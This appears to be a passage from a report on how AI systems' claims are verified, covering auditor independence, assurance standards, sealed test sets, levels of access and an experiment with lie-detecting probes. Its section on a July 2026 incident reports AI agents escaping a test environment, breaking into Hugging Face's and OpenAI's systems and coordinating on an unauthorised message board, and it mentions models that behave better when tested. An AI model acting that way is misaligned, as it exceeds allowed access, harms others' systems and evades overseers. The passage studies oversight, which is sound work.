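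Random assignment is harder to arrange for algorithms. The 42 audit firms that took part in the first year all measured a fixed list of pollutants by standard methods, so one could easily replace another. But a firm that can test a hiring tool might know nothing about medical software. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a client's business. A regulator could therefore choose a firm at random from those with the right skills and assign it for three years.

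Gujarat's auditors also did not have to decide what counted as pollution. With hiring software, the developer and the auditor may disagree about how to measure fairness, and the auditor may accept the developer's measure, as EY accepted Meta's definitions for Facebook. Paying EY centrally might have made it bolder, but would not have given it a standard to use in place of Meta's.

The effect on the factories depended on penalties. Most impact assessment laws set no minimum result, so a developer whose true impact ratio is 0.6 may face no consequence when an honest verifier reports it. Such a law would need to attach a consequence to a bad result, such as a department's refusal to buy the tool.

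### Four hard cases

In some common arrangements, the verifier is independent in one way and dependent in another. The table shows typical terms, which a contract or a law can change.

| Verifier | Who selects and pays | Who controls scope and access | Who controls the report | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor that the vendor hires | The vendor | The vendor, through the contract | Often the vendor | The vendor |
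| Government laboratory with a voluntary agreement | The government | Both parties, but the developer supplies the system | Depends on the agreement | Either party |
| Journalist without access | A news organisation | The journalist chooses the questions but sees only outputs | The news organisation | The news organisation |
| Evaluator embedded in the company | The company, or an outside employer with its consent | The company | Usually the company | The company |

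An audit that the vendor buys can still be worth reading, as Bogen shows with two audits of hiring software. HireVue, which sells video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA to check its claims about bias. HireVue released the report only to readers who accepted a legal agreement, and the report did not disclose how much influence the company had over the wording. A rival, pymetrics, paid academics before they delivered their results, through a research grant to their university. The academics published the contract, the audit plan and the budget. Pymetrics could remove proprietary information but could not edit or suppress the findings. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest. A reader has much better grounds to trust the pymetrics audit, although both audits fall in Bogen's middle category and would get grade 2 for who controls the auditor.

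A legal settlement can partly limit a company's control over who verifies its work. When Meta settled claims of discriminatory housing advertisements with the US Justice Department in 2022, it agreed to let an outside reviewer verify its compliance reports. Meta could propose the reviewer, but the government could object and ask the court to choose someone else. The court could also resolve disputes about what information Meta had to provide.

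A government laboratory does not depend on the developer for money, but may depend on it for access to its models. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The parties kept the details of the agreements private because of "commercial sensitivities". Bogen therefore placed the institute in the middle category. If a developer can withdraw from the agreement, a laboratory that wants to test its next model has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

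Nobody at the company can change the story of a journalist without access, but the journalist usually has to wait until the product is in use and judge it from its outputs. The company may also update the product without the journalist noticing, so a later test might not reproduce the first. A published failure can be strong evidence because the journalist needs only to show that it happened, but a clean result is much weaker evidence because there may be a fault in something the journalist could not see.

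An evaluator inside the company has the best access. Large companies often have internal audit teams whose job is to reduce risk rather than launch the product, so their incentives differ from those of the product teams. But management can still decide what the auditors investigate and whether anyone outside the company learns what they find. Having an outside party pay the evaluator helps only partly, since the company can still withdraw access. Some researchers also argue that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat results suggest that good incentives can overcome at least some of that bias.

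### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident in July 2026 put outside investigators in a similar position. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off. The models, running as agents, escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI.

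OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it had not released. The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. They found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's report likewise describes agents communicating unexpectedly through an internal software repository.

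The agreement between the two accounts is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate measurements. The agents ran on OpenAI's systems, so outsiders could study their reasoning only through records that the company held. OpenAI reports that the agents attacked its internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face, so an investigator would also want to know whether the agents could have altered those records. *Who Audits Whom* gives logs kept by the company grade 1 for evidence at best, however independent the people who read them are.

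METR itself called the investigation brief. A short investigation can answer specific questions well, but is less likely to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. METR also works with AI companies regularly, and Bogen notes that METR has said its earlier evaluations with such companies should not count as meaningful oversight. Still, unlike OpenAI's report, the outside report gives the public a reading of the agents' behaviour by people who do not work for the company that built them.

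### Whether to make outside audits compulsory

Companies can refuse voluntary investigations. A law could require an outside audit of every high-impact system, but opponents have four serious objections: the standards are immature, audits are expensive, they expose secrets, and there are too few qualified auditors.

The lack of standards is already causing disputes. Bogen describes how the lending company Upstart and its outside monitor tried to determine whether a less discriminatory model could be equally accurate. They reached an impasse over the correct method, mainly because they disagreed about how to treat statistical uncertainty. An audit law would produce many such disputes. But verifying a claim requires less agreement than judging a system. Two people who disagree about whether 0.8 is fair can still agree that the tool advanced 40 of 100 women. A law could therefore require verification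 of reported figures first and add minimum results later.

Cost is a stronger objection for small developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even a basic audit of one of the most capable general-purpose systems costs $300,000 to $600,000. A developer with 1,000 customers could recover $300,000 by charging each of them $300, but one with three customers would have to charge each $100,000. A simple hiring tool should cost much less to check, and the law could reserve thorough audits for riskier systems. In Gujarat, the economists tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

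Companies also worry about trade secrets and personal data. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers. AI auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and could face penalties for leaks. The public could receive a summary, while the board and, in some cases, a regulator received the full report. Regulators should insist on the full report, because a company that is allowed to redact trade secrets may be tempted to redact embarrassing findings too. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, which would make secrecy less attractive.

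The shortage of auditors makes independence harder to achieve. Many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in a company they audit, but let other specialists contribute if they disclose theirs. Dependence on a single client is also hard to avoid. Financial audit rules often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees, and a firm with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each.

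Accreditation, a licence that a public body can withdraw, deters false reports only if someone repeats enough of the auditors' work to catch them. It is the usual answer to doubts about auditors' quality, but auditors in Gujarat already needed certification and could lose it, and they still reported false readings on a large scale.

A public oversight board could do that. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board would set standards, examine audits and revoke accreditation. One weakness of the American model is that companies still hire their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to rotate auditors when Congress debated the reform, but Congress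 did not adopt that requirement.

Auditors would also be more careful if they had to pay for the harm that their negligence causes. Requiring lead auditors to sign their audits helps too, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that this improved financial audits. But liability can make auditors say less rather than investigate more thoroughly, as Albert suspected of the firms that audited the online platforms. A liability rule should therefore punish auditors for refusing to give an opinion without justification, as well as for giving a careless one.

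### Levels of assurance for the most advanced AI

Brundage and colleagues propose audits for companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They want auditors to examine a company's security, management and unreleased systems as well as its products. They define four levels of assurance, and each higher level relies less on the company's word.

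| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor can detect | Safeguards for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| 2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Negligence, and selective reporting of favourable results | Accreditation, published terms, waiting periods for staff who change sides, and limits on reliance on one client |
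| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Payment from a source other than the company |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

The January 2026 proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Only level 1 was in use at the time, and the contributors thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in 2027 with enough investment. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing.

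The plan to require that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor only from level 3 is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Gujarat, where companies' control over their auditors corrupted even routine audits of the cheapest kind. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger and call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026, before the industry grows around the present arrangement.

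The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters most for self-reported results. At level 1, the auditor runs some new tests but accepts most of what the company says about its own tests. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads some of its testing logs, and confirms that the audited model is the one in use. For the CV tool, the level 2 steps could reveal the seven missing results and the outdated version if the developer had kept its logs.

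## Checking documents, recalculating figures and repeating tests

Even an honest, well-paid verifier can approve a wrong figure if the job is only to read the developer's report. A check provides more evidence beyond the developer's word when the verifier repeats more of the work. The table orders six methods by how much the verifier repeats. The effort given for each is a rough guess at what it would take to check one figure, the CV tool's impact ratio of 0.8, if the developer cooperates.

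| Method | What the verifier needs | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the file is complete | The assessment and a list of required contents | An hour |
| Trace the figure to its records | Test reports, logs and version numbers | A day |
| Recalculate it from the raw data | Each applicant's sex and the tool's decision | A day or two |
| Rerun the developer's test | The same CVs and the same version of the software | Several days |
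| Test on data the verifier chose | New CVs and a way to run the tool on them | Weeks |
| Observe the system in use | The employer's records of applicants and decisions | Months |

### What each method can catch

A clerk with no knowledge of software can check that a form is complete. This check catches a blank box or a missing test report but not a false figure, because a form can be complete and still contain wrong numbers.

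The verifier traces the 0.8 from the form to the test report, and from the report to the log of the test run. This catches copying errors, results from an older version, and numbers that didn't come from any test. The verifier should then start from the log and check whether each run was reported. If the log contains eight runs and the form reports one, seven results are missing from the form. This second check works only if the developer kept a full log and handed all of it over. Tracing won't reveal an error in the test script, because the same wrong number appears in every document.

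Recalculation can reveal such an error if the verifier starts from the right data. In the earlier example, the developer's script skipped 20 women's files that the tool could not open, and reported a ratio of 1. If the developer supplies a spreadsheet of the 180 applicants the tool processed, the verifier will also get 1. Only the original list of 200 applicants shows that 20 women are missing. The verifier also has to trust that the spreadsheet records the tool's real decisions.

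If the verifier repeats the test, it doesn't have to trust the developer's record of the results. It gives the same 200 CVs to the same version of the tool and compares each decision with the one the developer recorded. If the tool has no random element, a mismatch points to altered records, different settings or a different version. Getting old software to run again can account for much of the cost. But the developer still chose the CVs, so if it reported only the best of eight tests, repeating that test will reproduce the flattering result.

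The verifier can avoid this by choosing the data. Researchers call a test external validation when the CVs come from a place or period that played no part in the tool's development. Running the tool on 10,000 CVs is cheap, and calculating selection rates for men and women requires only the applicants' sex. Finding out whether the tool advanced the right people costs much more, because experienced recruiters would need 500 hours, at three minutes per CV, to judge who was qualified. A cheaper test uses pairs of CVs that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name. It shows whether the tool reacts to names, but not whether it penalises career breaks.

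Tests of the software alone also miss what people do with its output. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hiring system that spreads candidates over several pages, where recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. Such a tool could advance men and women at similar rates and still put most of the women on the second page. A verifier who observes the system in use can compare applicants' positions with the list of people interviewed. The verifier can also ask recruiters to read a random sample of rejected CVs without telling them what the tool decided. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, likewise warns that a system may seem fair in laboratory tests and still discriminate in use. The main drawback of observation is that any errors harm real applicants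 while the verifier gathers evidence.

The quicker methods are still useful when the verifier also uses the slower ones. If a large test on new CVs gives a ratio of 0.75, the verifier has good reason to doubt the developer's 0.8 but doesn't know what went wrong. The verifier might find the cause in an afternoon by reading the log.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for auditors checking information other than past financial accounts, defines two levels of assurance, or how sure auditors are of their conclusions.

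For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level" and states the conclusion positively. For the CV tool, the statement might be "The impact ratio is correct in all material respects." For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that nothing has come to light to suggest that the ratio is wrong. A hurried reader could mistake the second statement for the first, so the auditor's report must explain that limited assurance is substantially lower. ICAEW's *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* points out that even reasonable assurance never reduces the risk to nil.

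For reasonable assurance, the auditor must understand the developer's internal controls over the figure and confirm that they exist by some means other than asking staff. For limited assurance, the auditor only has to consider the process that produced the figure. At either level, an auditor who notices signs of a serious error must investigate further, but one who never opens the test log has no reason to ask about the other seven runs.

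At both levels in the standard, the auditor must ask the developer for a written statement that it has provided all the relevant information it knows of. A developer that selectively reported its results would then have to sign a false statement. The standard also counts omissions as misstatements.

The auditor must decide how large an error has to be before it matters, which accountants call *materiality*. A 3% tolerance would be too loose for the CV tool, because miscounting a single woman changes the ratio by 2.5%, enough to cross the four-fifths threshold.

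Readers should also check which claim the assurance covers. An auditor can properly give reasonable assurance that version 2.1 advanced 40 of 100 women in the developer's test. That assurance doesn't cover how the tool will treat next year's applicants, which the employer may care about more.

### Fixed criteria

An auditor needs criteria for judging the evidence. Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent external auditor checks a system against a published list of conditions to decide whether it complies with a law or standard. Each condition must be specific enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous answer. Lam and colleagues also want auditors to be accredited and the results to be at least partly published.

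They drew up such a list for New York City's hiring law. Some of the criteria concern the organisation, such as whether somebody is accountable for the risk of bias and has enough influence to change the product. Others concern the figure itself:

- The developer must justify its choice of data and of what counts as a positive outcome.
- It must disclose every setting that a user can change and identify those that affect who gets selected.
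- It must report the uncertainty around each impact ratio.
- It must test whether the gap in selection rates is statistically significant, using a method suited to the sample size.

Lam and colleagues distinguish *direct assessment*, in which the auditor tests the system, from *indirect verification*, in which the auditor reviews tests that the developer ran. Their New York criteria are for indirect verification. The developer submits documents, and the auditor forms a first opinion and then checks whether the evidence is genuine, for example by watching the developer repeat a calculation during an interview. Watching the developer repeat a calculation is a weaker check than recalculating the figure independently, because a script that skipped 20 files the first time will skip them again.

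Lam and colleagues argue that indirect verification can make auditors more independent, since people who run a test may lack the distance to judge it. That concern is fair, but a second verifier can provide the distance, as the engineering colleges did when they repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat. Lam and colleagues accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. All six work for BABL AI, which has carried out audits under the New York law since 2022, so they know the practical problems and also have a commercial interest in the method.

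Their list covers the developer's most recent analysis but omits an important question, which is how many analyses came before it. A developer with eight sets of CVs could justify its choice of the best one and meet every condition. Adding that question would fix this. Bogen also recommends setting the range of acceptable results before the test. Otherwise an auditor who sees 0.78 may be tempted to decide that it is close enough.

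A later standard from ISO, the international standards organisation, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify companies' AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025). Certification should make careless testing less likely, but it covers how a company manages its AI, so a buyer can't treat it as confirmation of a particular impact ratio.

### How many applicants a test needs

Suppose the verifier confirms that the tool advanced 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the women's rate was 0.8 times the men's. The next 200 applicants would probably give a somewhat different ratio by chance. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the ratio is. If many verifiers drew new samples and each calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

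The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio. A ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so its errors are lopsided, and taking the logarithm makes them roughly symmetrical. If the tool advances *a* of *m* women and *b* of *n* men, the standard error of the logarithm is

√(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n).

For the CV tool, the calculation has three steps.

1. The standard error is √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) = √0.025 ≈ 0.158.
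2. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.533 to 0.087.
3. Converting these limits back from logarithms gives an interval from 0.59 to 1.09.

The next table repeats the calculation for larger tests with the same selection rates.

| Applicants of each sex | Standard error of the logarithm | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.158 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
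| 400 | 0.079 | 0.69 to 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many applicants. A verifier needs about 5,000 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of showing that a tool with a true ratio of 0.75 falls below 0.8. Few employers have that many for one kind of job, so the verifier may have to combine data from several employers, whose applicants may differ.

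The number of people selected matters as much as the number who apply. If the tool advanced only 8 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men, the ratio would still be 0.8, but the interval would run from 0.33 to 1.94. Tests of highly selective tools therefore need far more applicants, as do comparisons of small groups.

The verifier can use the same formula to interpret a disagreement between two tests. Suppose the verifier tries 200 new CVs and gets a ratio of 0.7, with the tool advancing 35 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. If both tests sampled the same population, chance would produce a gap at least this large between their ratios more than half the time. The lower ratio is therefore hardly evidence that the developer misreported its result. With 10,000 applicants of each sex in both tests, chance would almost never produce such a gap. Rerunning the test on the developer's own CVs avoids chance differences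 between samples, because both tests cover the same people.

The interval accounts only for chance in who was sampled. It doesn't correct for unusual CVs, a faulty script or seven unreported tests, so a very large test can produce a narrow interval around a wrong result.

### Sealed test sets

A developer who knows the test cases can tune a system to them, even unintentionally. A *sealed test set* prevents this because the tester keeps the cases secret and runs the system on them itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software this way for years. It has separate evaluations for *one-to-one* matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate, and *one-to-many* search, which looks for a face in a database, as the police do.

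Patrick Grother, a NIST computer scientist, said in AFCEA's *NIST Program Helps Unmask Facial Recognition Spoofers* that the agency runs developers' software on images that are "sort of hidden away". *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the testing, and NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) covers the terms.

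1. The developer signs the agreement and sends NIST encrypted, ready-to-run software. Anonymous entries are not allowed.
2. NIST runs the software on a small set of validation images and checks that the output is identical to what the developer obtained. These images need not resemble the secret ones.
3. NIST measures the software's speed and then runs the full test. The software may not learn from the test images or contact any server. If it tries to make a connection, NIST stops all the developer's tests and deletes its reports.
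4. NIST calculates error rates, including rates for specific population groups, and publishes them under the developer's name.

The developer can withdraw unnoticed only before NIST receives the software, so it can't see the results before deciding whether to have them published. It may submit a new version only every four months, partly because it could use the scores from frequent submissions to tune the software to the secret images. Eight submissions would take at least 28 months, and NIST would publish the results. NIST normally shows only a developer's two most recent algorithms on its main pages, but it archives the earlier reports. It renamed the programme in 2023 and states that the submission procedures did not change.

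Outside testing at this scale also produces results that developers have little reason to advertise. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the latest one-to-one results still show differences in performance between demographic groups. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October the agency began requiring new entrants to the one-to-many test to meet a minimum one-to-one accuracy. This may save effort, but the published one-to-many results will no longer include the weakest newcomers, so their average may make the market look more accurate than it is.

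A good NIST score applies only to the version NIST tested, not to all of the developer's products. Under the agreement, developers can submit software that is not on sale or in use, so a police force still has to confirm that it bought the tested version. The force's cameras may also take worse pictures than the pictures used in the test. Some advanced AI models can tell a test from ordinary use, and keeping the test secret doesn't help if a model behaves better when tested.

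Hiring tools would be harder to test this way because recruiters can disagree about who is qualified, whereas two photographs either show the same person or they don't. A public laboratory would need separate collections of CVs for nurses, drivers and accountants, and would have to replace them as jobs changed. It could start with selection rates in a few common occupations, since measuring these rates does not require judging who is qualified.

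### Missing data on race and sex

A verifier can't calculate an impact ratio without knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and many applicants decline to state their race or sex. Leaving these applicants out keeps the ratio accurate only if the tool treats them much like the others in their group, which the verifier usually can't check. Lam and colleagues' criteria therefore require the developer to disclose how many applicants have no recorded race or sex.

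Guessing applicants' sex from their names fills gaps in the data but biases the result in the developer's favour. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.8. A program then guesses sex from first names and mislabels 10% of each group, regardless of whether the tool advanced them. The group labelled "women" now contains 90 women and 10 men, so its expected selection rate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41. The rate for the group labelled "men" falls to 0.49, and the ratio rises to about 0.84 although the tool made the same decisions. Lam and colleagues require the developer to carry such errors through to the reported ratio. The developer therefore has to estimate how often the guesses are wrong by collecting the true answer from at least some applicants.

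### Updates after the test

Even a thorough check covers the system only as it was on a particular date. Under the IAASB standard, auditors must consider events up to the date of their report and respond if they later learn of facts that would have changed it, but they have no duty to keep testing. Lam and colleagues' criteria generally accept an analysis that is less than a year old. If a supplier retrains its tool every three months, such an analysis may be three versions out of date.

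A system can also change while the model inside it stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and give examples such as a looser filter or a new source of data. For advanced AI systems, they warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They propose periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as management, along with a new review after each major change and automatic monitoring of the system's behaviour.

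Two inexpensive checks would help an employer tell whether a simple hiring tool has changed since it was tested. The verifier can record a digital fingerprint of the tested software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the employer can compare it with the fingerprint of the installed version. The fingerprint has to cover the settings file too, or it won't change when someone sets a new cut-off. If the tool runs on the supplier's servers, the employer can submit the same 200 CVs every month and look for changed decisions. An update that changes a random 1% of decisions has an 87% chance of changing at least one of these 200. If either check shows a change, the employer could ask for a new test before relying on the old ratio.

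## What a verifier needs to see

To recalculate the CV tool's impact ratio, a verifier needs a list of applicants and the tool's decisions. Finding out why the tool rejects qualified women may require looking inside the software. Developers resist requests to inspect the software more strongly, and how much they should have to show is one of the main disputes about AI audits.

### Levels of access

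Suppose the CV tool is a neural network, which turns a CV into numbers and passes them through several layers of calculations. The settings of these calculations are the network's *weights*, which the developer finds by training the network on examples. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular CV are its *activations*. The last layer produces a score, which the tool compares with the cut-off. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access to such a system.

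| Access | What the verifier gets | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The outputs for any inputs the verifier chooses | Count how many men and women the tool advances |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as scores or activations | See how close rejected women came to the cut-off |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights, and the ability to retrain it | Trace which parts of a CV lower the score |
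| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Find the seven results that the developer left out |

White-box and outside-the-box access each let a verifier check things the other doesn't. The weights contain no record of how many tests the developer ran, so a verifier with white-box access still needs the documents to find the seven missing results. A verifier with only the documents can't run the tool on new CVs.

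### The case for more than outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that a verifier with black-box access can show that a fault exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every possible input. Suppose the CV tool rejects anyone who mentions a particular women's college. A test on 10,000 CVs will miss this if none of them mentions the college. A verifier with the weights can calculate how the score would change if each part of a CV changed slightly, and use this to search for phrases that lower it instead of guessing them.

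Outputs can also mislead, for example if the developer has added a filter that corrects some of the model's answers, because a black-box test can't separate the filter's effects from the model's. Documents help the verifier decide what to test. If they show that everyone who labelled the training CVs as good or bad worked in banking, the verifier knows to test the model on applicants from other industries.

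Full access doesn't guarantee an explanation, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a network's internals are imperfect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, and their results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since a necessary minimum can still be insufficient. The access a verifier needs depends on the claim being checked. A verifier can check an impact ratio from the tool's outputs alone, but may need more than outputs to check a claim that the tool ignores an applicant's sex, because that claim is about how the tool works.

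### Trade secrets and personal data

A model's weights are often its developer's most valuable property. Training one of the most advanced models costs tens of millions of dollars, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), and anyone who copied the weights could run the model without that expense. Companies and governments also want to keep the weights of the most capable models secret for national security reasons.

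While lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, Google objected more broadly that there would "always be better methods" of verifying a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for an impact ratio, but testing inputs and outputs cannot reveal the seven missing results.

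Privacy is a separate concern, because a hiring tool's training data may include real people's CVs. Restricting a verifier to outputs doesn't remove either risk. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that ordinary queries can be enough to extract training data from a model or work out some of its characteristics.

Casper and colleagues propose that the developer keep the weights on its own servers and run the verifier's programs there, after the verifier has tested them on a mock model. Some seemingly harmless requests could still let the verifier reconstruct the weights, so somebody has to settle disputes about such requests. Like Brundage and colleagues, Casper and colleagues also support on-site work and penalties for leaks. They compare on-site audits to nuclear site inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more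 than 300 inspectors. They think that, with these measures, the remaining risk could be comparable to the risk from the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

Working on site doesn't guarantee enough access, though. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. These terms probably limited the investigation more than the location did.

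Software can also let outsiders analyse private data without receiving a copy. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that in 2023 the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist content online, used such software to let researchers study viewing data from the video platform Dailymotion. The non-profit OpenMined built the software. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a similar experiment, in which an outsider with no direct access to a language model's training data checked whether it covered certain biological agents.

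### An experiment with access, data and computing power

Most of this debate concerns access alone, but a verifier also needs test cases and computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured how much each of the three contributes. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to act as auditors in three tasks. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) it had. The number of parameters stood for computing power.

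| | Fairness gap | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How far apart are the selection rates of two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer to this input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access | The decision, then the score, then three hidden layers | The same | The reply, then word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
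| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure of success | Average error of the estimated gap | AUC | AUC |

They ran each combination 64 times, changing the random choices in the training and the data, to see how much the results depended on chance.

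Enlarging the probe reduced the average error in the estimated fairness gap by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The CV tool's fairness gap is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so an error of 0.10 could make the gap appear to be zero.

Data matters here because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. With four queries, two from each group, an auditor who simply subtracts one group's selection rate from the other's can only get a gap of 0, 0.5 or 1. Access to the model's hidden layers does little to make that estimate more precise.

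The result for computing power is less relevant to an ordinary audit. The probes had to learn from 1,155 other models how to estimate a gap from a few queries, whereas a verifier with 10,000 CVs can just subtract two selection rates, which takes almost no computing power. Some of the smallest probes also had only one or two units per layer, which probably exaggerates the benefit of enlarging them.

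**Altered answers.** In this task, half of the answers were ones the model had given to a different input. A probe given only the decisions had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, adding the score raised the AUC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the average AUC to about 0.69. That average includes probes with too little data to work well. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

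An altered decision looks like any other decision, so seeing more decisions doesn't help a verifier detect one. The system's internal calculations can reveal that an answer did not come from the input it is paired with, and a developer would find it harder to fake several layers of these calculations consistently.

The language models classified simple statements as true or false, in some cases after an instruction to deceive the user. The lie-detection probe's input included the user's message and the model's reply, but not that instruction. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUC by at most 0.035.

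The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not learned from. With the most data and full access, the AUC averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. It was close to 0.5 for Llama and Mistral when a model hid its knowledge by picking a wrong answer to a hazardous question. More data often worsened the results on new lies, and more access worsened them for some of these lies, perhaps because the probe specialised in the lies it had seen. A developer or auditor who reports a 99% score for a lie detector should therefore say which lies the score covers.

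### When one resource can replace another

The lie detection results show how much the trade-off between data and access varies between models. The table gives the average AUC for the largest probe. The columns without a hidden layer still include the word probabilities.

| Language model | 100 conversations, no hidden layer | 3,000 conversations, no hidden layer | 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 3,000 conversations, one hidden layer |
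|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Thirty times as much data more than made up for the missing layer for Mistral, just offset it for Gemma, and fell far short for Qwen. A law that set one level of access for every model would give verifiers too little for some models and more than they need for others. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify the combination of access, data and computing power for each kind of audit.

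The answer is clearer in the other two tasks. More queries can replace access when the verifier wants to measure a fairness gap, but no number of queries was a substitute when the probe had to detect altered answers from decisions alone. A company that refuses to show a hiring tool's internals could therefore offer a verifier many more queries, as long as the verifier has some other assurance that the answers are genuine.

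These conclusions need testing on real hiring software. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and 865 parameters each, and Goyal and colleagues trained them on synthetic data. Other auditing methods might also do better than their probes with the same resources. They studied access only up to activations, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of access to weights, training data or documents.

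A verifier also needs data and computing power, because a right of access is of little use without the means to run the tests. Under AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, evaluators should have adequate computing power and time, open-ended queries and, ideally, access to a model's internals. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Projects that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, data, funding or model access behind them achieved partial independence at most.

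### Proving a figure without revealing the model

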